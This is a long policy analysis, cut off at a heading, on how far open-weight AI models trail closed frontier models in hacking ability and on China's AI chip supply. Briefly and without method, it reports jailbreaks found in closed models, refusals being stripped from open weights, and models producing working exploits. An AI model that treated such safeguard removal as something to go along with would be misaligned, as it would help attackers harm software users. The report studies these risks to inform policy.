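AISI reports that the gap in hacking is narrowing. Open models released between January and September 2025 trailed the frontier by six to ten months, compared with four to seven months in mid-2026. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap rose from three months to four.

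The findings conflict partly because they use different starting points. R1 appeared unusually soon after the model it imitated, so almost any later period looks worse when compared with it. AISI started from an average over most of 2025, and it measured only one field.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. If open models come out every four months, each matching the closed frontier of four months earlier, the lag grows from four months at each release to eight just before the next. Measuring only on release days would give four months, while averaging over the whole period would give about six, even though the pace of development is the same.

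Small changes in an index are even weaker evidence. Epoch AI described its first gap as about 7 points and its second as about 8, but the two editions of the index effectively use different scales. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about 6 points apart in the 2025 data (144 and 150) but about 3 points apart in the 2026 data (147 and 150). Individual scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, then eight months old, and GPT-5.5, which came out the same week. Some of the error affects all models alike and cancels out, but a change in the gap from three months to four is too small to count as a trend.

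Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to the common practice of judging every past model on one set of tests, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Newer models score near the maximum on old tests. On one of CAISI's high-school mathematics benchmarks, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so anyone relying on that test would conclude that the gap had closed.

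New tests can give the opposite impression. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, the American and British institutes tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, and gives distillation as a possible reason for the gap. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards and could give Kimi K3 only a selection of tests.

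Part of this large gap in scores closed within weeks. In August Z.ai reported 54.4% on the same benchmark for GLM-5.3, more than double the 24.4% of GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April. The test set-ups differ somewhat, but in about four months an open model apparently came close to a closed model's result that had been exceptional. When the frontier moves fast, a lag of a few months can mean a very large difference in ability, and a constant lag looks like a widening gap to anyone comparing scores.

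April's closed models also provide the best available test of whether open models will keep following closed ones. AISI considered the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 one of the largest it had seen in hacking ability, and in July it would not predict whether open models would repeat it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provided a partial answer by December. It tests an open model whose weights came out in November and a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The two performed about equally, and neither completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Open developers seem to have needed six or seven months to follow the April jump.

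So the open models have not reached parity, and the estimates together show no clear trend towards it or away from it.

### Why parity may be the wrong threshold

Parity would matter a great deal to a company that sells access to closed models, but its importance for the coordination window is less clear, because a constant lag of any length only delays the public availability of a dangerous capability. Suppose that in January 2027 closed models become able to guide an amateur through building a biological weapon. Anyone could download that capability in November if the lag is ten months, in May if it is four months, and in January if there is no lag.

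The date matters because nobody can undo a release. Copies run on private machines, where the developer cannot watch for misuse or ban users. Closed models have serious weaknesses too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Google and xAI can fix their models, but Z.ai cannot fix copies of GLM-5.2 that other people hold.

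Safeguards built into the weights offer little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused when CAISI used it as an agent to develop attacks on real software. The safety group SaferAI found that it refused none of their offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Even if a model refused every harmful request, users with the weights could remove the refusals using well-known techniques. Licences don't help much either. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have more restrictive terms than standard open-source licences, which may influence companies but not criminals.

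If released models can't be withdrawn, the absolute capability of the best downloadable model is a more useful sign than its distance from the frontier, and that capability has risen quickly. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI scored DeepSeek R1 at 16.7% and Kimi K2 Thinking, released ten months later, at 40%. In June 2026 the best open model stalled a third of the way through a simulated network attack, but in July Kimi K3 completed one. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Anyone with suitable hardware can now produce such attacks, however far ahead the closed models are.

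Running the largest of these models still takes a server with several expensive chips. That barrier is also temporary, because Epoch AI has found that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less of their release.

An absolute threshold is hard to choose. No government or institute has established at which score on which test a downloadable model becomes too dangerous to allow, and the answer will differ between hacking and biology. The lag at least indicates roughly how much time would remain once someone had chosen a threshold. If a closed model showed a capability that every government wanted to keep off the internet, and the lag was four to seven months, they would have that long to recognise the danger, agree on a rule and make every open developer obey it, whereas arms-control agreements have usually taken years.

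An agreement reached after that point could still limit the next generation of models, so one bad release would not close the window entirely. But governments would have to live with the released capability permanently.

### The case for defenders

AISI takes a more hopeful view of the lag, calling it "preparation time" in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. If defenders fix a flaw in April, attackers who get an open model capable of finding it in October can't exploit it. A constant lag would also mean that defenders always have access to stronger models than attackers can download.

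The level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous rises as defences improve. A model that would have severely disrupted the networks of 2025 might do little damage to those of 2028.

Defenders can also use open models. Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights, investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models in 2026. Safeguards on American frontier models blocked the work as hacking, so the company used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. Z.ai argues that an open world needs an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

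Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates this. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The Firefox experiment partly supports his point, because its attacks worked after the developers had written the fix but before it reached people's computers. Defenders could shorten that delay, but they have little time when a model can produce an attack from a published fix for $1,000.

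The strength of the defenders' case depends on the kind of harm. It is fairly strong for software, because a patch can reach millions of machines in days and a fixed flaw usually stays fixed. It is much weaker for biology, because there is no equivalent patch for a new pathogen and a six-month head start is short for developing and distributing a vaccine. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models CAISI tested. Supporters of open release also cite privacy, low cost and research that requires access to the weights, and AISI accepts that these benefits are real.

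### Developers who held something back

If the release date matters most, a developer can help by delaying it. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld its weights, saying the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed two more weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. It gave selected security partners controlled access in the meantime and published the weights on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the documentation as saying the new skills were greatest "further up the exploitation chain", meaning closer to a finished attack.

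The model's capability was only partly a surprise, since Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The two-week delay also added little to a lag of several months. The partners may have repaired some flaws in that time, but whatever Z.ai did to strengthen the model's refusals would last only until someone removed them, and the company acknowledged that it could not control what users did with the weights. Still, the episode shows that a leading open developer is willing to delay a release because of what a model can do.

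Moonshot tried to remove a capability instead. It took material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before the open release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
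| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

This lasts longer than a refusal because users can't bring out abilities the model never learned, although further training could restore some of them. But the cuts reduced the number of tasks the model could solve by only about a tenth, and the released version still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and by its own count it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher.

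Under that standard, each developer measures its release against the most dangerous model already available, so a single careless release raises the limit for all of them. The limit can't come back down, because no one can withdraw the earlier model.

Developers have commercial reasons not to wait long before publishing a model's weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) sees this as a practical way for Moonshot to compete with American companies.

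Governments have so far done little to delay open-weight releases. The White House has a voluntary process for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk. It reportedly did not cover open models when it began, but by August the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. In China, Xi Jinping has endorsed open weights while insisting on human control of AI. Chinese AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to the Stanford researcher Graham Webster. CAISI and AISI can test a model before its weights are published, as they did with Kimi K3. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but Moonshot later published the weights.

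## Huawei's AI chips and China's domestic supply

Governments can still restrict the chips that developers need to train stronger AI models, even though they can't recall models already published. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since 2022. How long it can keep doing so depends on whether China learns to make enough AI chips itself. That depends largely on Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line.

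### From design to finished chip

Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei design chips and pay other companies to make them. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print finer patterns, though not the finest, by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive.

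According to Epoch AI, the best mass-production process at SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that prints and processes wafers), fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's new Rubin chips with a process that fits about 224 million. Defects are spread evenly across a wafer, so the share of chips that work falls exponentially as chip size increases. If 70% of the 137-square-millimetre phone chips made with a process work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips made with it would.

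High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from different factories than the processor, which make it by stacking memory chips. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a very densely wired base.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Main export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei, Cambricon | Limits on selling China the strongest chips |
| Lithography | ASML | A few DUV machines a year | Limits on selling advanced machines |
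| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC | Ban on foreign foundries making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC | Ban on sales |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Few; most bonding tools are unrestricted |

The United States began its controls in October 2022 by banning exports to China of chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100. It added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls in December 2024. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire says that limits on chipmaking equipment have held SMIC back.

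Huawei got around the controls by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that Huawei obtained about 3 million processor dies (single pieces of silicon) this way, with the combined computing power of about 1 million H100s. Chinese firms also stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before the ban took effect. Analysts who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found TSMC processors and Korean memory.

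The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, is a better test of what China can make because it relies much more on SMIC. It is rated at about half the speed of an H100, down from about three quarters for the 910C. McGuire saw this drop as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies so that more of them would work.

### Estimating Huawei's output

AI chips need memory, so Epoch AI estimated how much Huawei could get in 2026 and how many chips that would be enough for.

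| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million much faster chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would then be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the estimate's error range.

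Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. That figure counts only chips with Chinese HBM, so it doesn't show a fall from 4%. Counted that way, Nvidia's lead shrinks from nearly 200-fold in 2026 to about 100-fold in 2028, which means Huawei's share doubles. The lead is the product of two ratios. Nvidia's usable HBM falls from 73 times what Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold.

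The 1% figure may understate what China can make alone, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR. Those chips add about 380,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, three times as much as the chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR has no HBM, based partly on its low bandwidth and a photograph. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a 950PR and list its memory as HBM, though that may only be Huawei's label. If the memory is HBM from a Chinese factory, China makes far more HBM than Epoch AI thinks.

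Earlier estimates of Huawei's chip production were poor. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would finish 200,000 to 300,000, because it lacked the HBM to finish more. In December McGuire tested his conclusion against a deliberately aggressive figure of 800,000, which is how many Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made. If so, American officials were wrong by a factor of four, a mistake similar to the CIA's about Soviet uranium in 1947.

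McGuire's conclusion holds despite the error, because even 800,000 chips gave Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025. The ratio of the two companies' computing power is much more certain than the number of Huawei chips.

### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, then used the amount of heat these could remove to calculate how much power the computers inside could use. They excluded one group of buildings that had too little cooling for AI chips. They judged from moving fans and water vapour that three of the four remaining buildings were running. They assumed that each building held the chips Huawei had been selling four months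 before it opened.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90% confidence range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because satellite images can't show which chips are in the racks. Epoch AI projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028. Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 at another campus in Inner Mongolia, which also uses Ascend chips, and projects 388,000 there by the third quarter of 2027.

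### Signs of progress in 2026

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips and said the system already handles substantial customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports a typical wait of 277 milliseconds for the first word, then about 138 tokens (word fragments) a second. Anyone can inspect the code, but the speeds are DeepSeek's own figures from a two-hour sample. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), adds that the chips were 950DTs, the version with faster memory, and that the system had already processed and stored 97% of the input. Chinese chips can serve a strong model to paying users, but this is inference (running a trained model), where Huawei's disadvantage is smallest.

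The claims about training are harder to assess. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April, and Reuters later reported that some of the training was done on Ascend chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) examined a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. He calculates that these could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, but he finds no proof that DeepSeek did the main run on them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

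In June, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham estimates that the run used 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 33 days of work, and finds Meituan's account technically consistent. But Meituan has not published the run's duration or failure rate, and the model scored below the frontier in outside tests. The chips' small memory suggests they are Huawei's 910B or something similar. TSMC made many of the dies for the 910B, so the run may not show what Chinese factories can do.

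Cunningham also estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

Chinese memory production is growing, but the figures for HBM are analysts' estimates. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. The company's shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in summer 2026. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese HBM production is 18 times its level at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Huawei's output would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

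China's chipmaking is furthest behind in lithography. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun making its own advanced DUV machines. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and described a Chinese EUV prototype that had yet to produce a chip.

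The Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed on 9 October that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A week later, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) described a prototype light source from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex. The company says 90% of the parts are Chinese and commercial production is three to five years away. But a light source is only one component of a lithography machine, and this one is far too weak for commercial use. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the publicity is meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

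### Leverage and traceability

A chokepoint gives governments leverage, because they can slow a rival down by refusing to sell to it. It also gives them traceability, because inspectors can count chips that all come from a few factories. China could end the leverage without ending the traceability, but people often conflate the two when they talk about losing "control over chips."

The United States would lose its leverage over who leads in AI once Chinese factories could make competitive AI chips in large numbers with Chinese lithography machines and memory. China will probably have the memory before the advanced lithography machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect until after 2030. For now, China is still more vulnerable to a disruption in chip supply, with 2.7 times the exposure of the United States according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

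Leverage over whether China can train a dangerous model at all is much weaker. At the 30% of rated speed that Huawei has reported for Ascend chips, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in four months would take about 170,000 H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the Ascend 950s whose memory is probably Chinese add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 alone. That is enough for nearly three such runs at once, although SMIC makes these chips largely on imported machines. Export controls have kept China's chip output far below Nvidia's, but they have not kept China below the caps on training compute that researchers have proposed, some of which are as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

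AI chips could still be traced if China made all of its own, provided it joined an agreement and opened its factories to inspectors. SMIC, CXMT and XMC would add only a few sites to the few dozen that inspectors would already have to watch. At those sites, inspectors could compare the number of wafers going in with the number of processors and memory stacks coming out. Counting HBM alone would no longer be enough, since half of Huawei's chips in 2026 probably don't use it.

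If China stayed out of an AI agreement, other governments would have to rely on estimates of its computing power. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as independent verification. At Horinger, the images showed the buildings and their cooling, but the high estimate for the chips inside was still four times the low one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about who the customers are.

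AI chips would become permanently untraceable if too many factories could make them for inspectors to monitor. Nothing suggests that this is close. The nearer danger is a stock of chips that nobody recorded before inspections began. The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 and Epoch AI's differ by 600,000 chips, several times what a hidden training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need. Huawei's production and sales records could resolve most of that difference if China shared them and other governments trusted them.

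Using leverage can also make chips harder to trace, because a company that cannot buy openly has a reason to hide its suppliers, as Huawei did when it ordered from TSMC through a shell company.

### Whether controls speed self-sufficiency

Many critics think export controls are creating the rival industry they were supposed to prevent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called a shift by DeepSeek to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. In October 2025, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* similarly linked the controls to faster Chinese chip production.

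This effect is easiest to see in software. Developers prefer Nvidia partly because its programming tools are mature. When they can't get Nvidia chips, they have to make Ascend chips work, and the problems they find help Huawei improve its tools. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its core programs. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. Cunningham thinks controls increasingly affect how Chinese developers design their models rather than whether they can build them.

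McGuire replies that the production figures show the controls are working. He calculates that Huawei could make a hundred times as many chips in 2027 and still produce less than half of Nvidia's computing power. Huawei can't even meet demand at home. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 the company put off selling its AI chips abroad.

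These figures show that Huawei's output is small, but not what it would have been without controls. China was building its own chip industry before the AI boom and would presumably have continued. The two sides are also partly talking about different controls. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on lithography machines and HBM limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. As long as Huawei sells everything it can produce, extra customers can't raise its output much in the short run, although their money helps pay for later factories. So McGuire has the better case for this decade, at least on manufacturing.

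The critics' case is stronger where Huawei can work around the controls. Huawei plans to make up for SMIC's less dense circuits by stacking processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The machines that bond the dies are mostly unrestricted. At Besi, the leading maker of one type, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and bonding large, hot AI processors will be much harder than bonding the phone chips it is starting with.

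## Smuggled, licensed and rented Nvidia chips

Chinese companies don't rely only on Huawei. They buy some Nvidia chips under US licences, smuggle others into the country and rent many more in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk tried to count all of China's computing power up to roughly the end of 2025. These are its figures for the foreign part:

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
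| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Renting abroad | about 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Together, the foreign routes supplied about twice as much computing power as Chinese-made chips. The figure for legal imports is fairly reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The figures for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations that involve a lot of guesswork. An inspector verifying a limit on AI would also care less about the totals than about how many of these chips could still be found.

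### How smuggling works

Smugglers have to buy through a company that the manufacturer can legally supply. The company, which is outside China and often in Southeast Asia, orders servers as if for its own data centre, and brokers then ship them to China. Resellers there can advertise them fairly openly, since Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that the United States has restricted.

Known smuggling cases range from a student with six chips to the largest, which involves the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that lacked the space to use them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, relays reports that the buyer was a Bangkok firm. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together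 have a few hundred. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and other parts of the indictment suggest they think at least half of all the chips got there.

### From known cases to a total

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduced this total because some allegations are wrong and some chips never arrived. Because investigators also miss a lot of smuggling, it then divided what was left by the share it thought they had detected.

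Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which nobody can measure directly. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the plausible range as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

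Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Singapore company Megaspeed (about 111,000) together account for nearly nine tenths of the documented total. The evidence against Megaspeed is much weaker, and without Megaspeed the total would be around 170,000.

Epoch AI's other method starts from the resale market in China. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 in 2024, that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the indictments and investigations.

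The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China, and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI averaged the two methods, which made this range narrower than the one from either method alone. Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the methods' errors differ. These two share several cases and many of the same newspaper investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

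A year earlier, much less was known. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. One of its sources was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS considered those data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's median for 2024 is close, at 169,000 chips, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's model of the resale market.

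The growth in smuggling is clearer than its total size. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China tripled between 2024 and 2025, mainly because smugglers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are each roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI doesn't know whether the growth has continued, since investigators have broken up several large operations and export rules have changed again.

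A single case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, published after Epoch AI's study, that one network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The earlier estimates may already include some of those chips.

### Customs records and Nvidia's denials

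Trade statistics offer evidence of possible smuggling that doesn't depend on what prosecutors or reporters find. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling in which exporters in Malaysia concealed the goods and importers in China, who were breaking no Chinese law, declared them. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

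That makes the higher estimates more believable but doesn't prove them. Customs services often disagree about where goods came from or how to classify them, and some of these servers may not have contained AI chips.

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. Much of the argument is now about Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had looked in more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many were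 in those warehouses.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. Huang resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

Nvidia could be right that the chips were in a warehouse and had not been smuggled. But even with its own sales records and access to the customer's sites, Nvidia at first failed to find more than a third of one customer's chips. A foreign inspector arriving years later would find it much harder to track chips down.

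### What China bought under licence

Licensed sales are the best documented. For several years, the United States repeatedly tightened its limits and Nvidia responded by designing chips that just met them. After the ban on the A100 in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips. The United States banned those a year later, so Nvidia introduced the H20. It has only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H200, but its unusually fast memory makes it very good at inference.

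| Period | Nvidia chips sold legally to China | Approximate number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| To October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| To April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| August to November 2026 | Mainly H200 | probably under 100,000 | probably under 100,000 |

The first three rows are ChinaTalk's estimates. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, which stopped sales. It relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

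In December 2025 the US government went further and agreed to allow sales of the H200, a full-strength chip from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalized the change in January. Licences reportedly capped each customer at 75,000 chips. According to IFP, a think tank that opposes the sales, Nvidia had 250,000 H200s made for China.

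Hardly any of the chips arrived for months. Beijing was pressing its technology companies to use domestic chips and showed little enthusiasm for the offer. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that the first shipments came only in August. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in a single quarter before it stopped shipping them. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the company announced the halt on an earnings call on 17 November, when Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether it was permanent.

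Nvidia hasn't published the number of chips behind that $2.4 billion. Several of Epoch AI's smuggling cases imply a price of about $25,000 per H100. If an H200 costs a little more, $2.4 billion would buy somewhat fewer than 100,000 chips. Grunewald had estimated 40,000 the week before the announcement.

In the nearly one year they were permitted, licensed sales therefore supplied perhaps a seventh as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Licence approvals would have been a very misleading guide to what China has, because the Chinese government and Nvidia each also had a say in whether the chips were delivered.

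### Why nobody knows how much China rents

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could usually rent them legally. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

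The public learned of these deals from reporters because nobody had to register them. ChinaTalk asked all four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. Customers can also spread their work over several providers or rent through shell companies.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper bound, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip designers sold between 2022 and 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and capacity reserved for the leading American AI developers. The remaining 9 million or so are chips that someone could in principle rent.

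King thinks the truth is probably near the lower figure, which fits ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million. The 9 million figure is the size of the market, and Chinese companies can't have rented all of it. But the lower figure counts only deals that reporters discovered, so it is a minimum, like the count of known smuggling cases.

ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. This objection is probably wrong, because most of the data in training moves between chips in the same building, while the developer mostly sends instructions and receives results. Alibaba and ByteDance's experience also counts against it. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

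### The November 2026 rule

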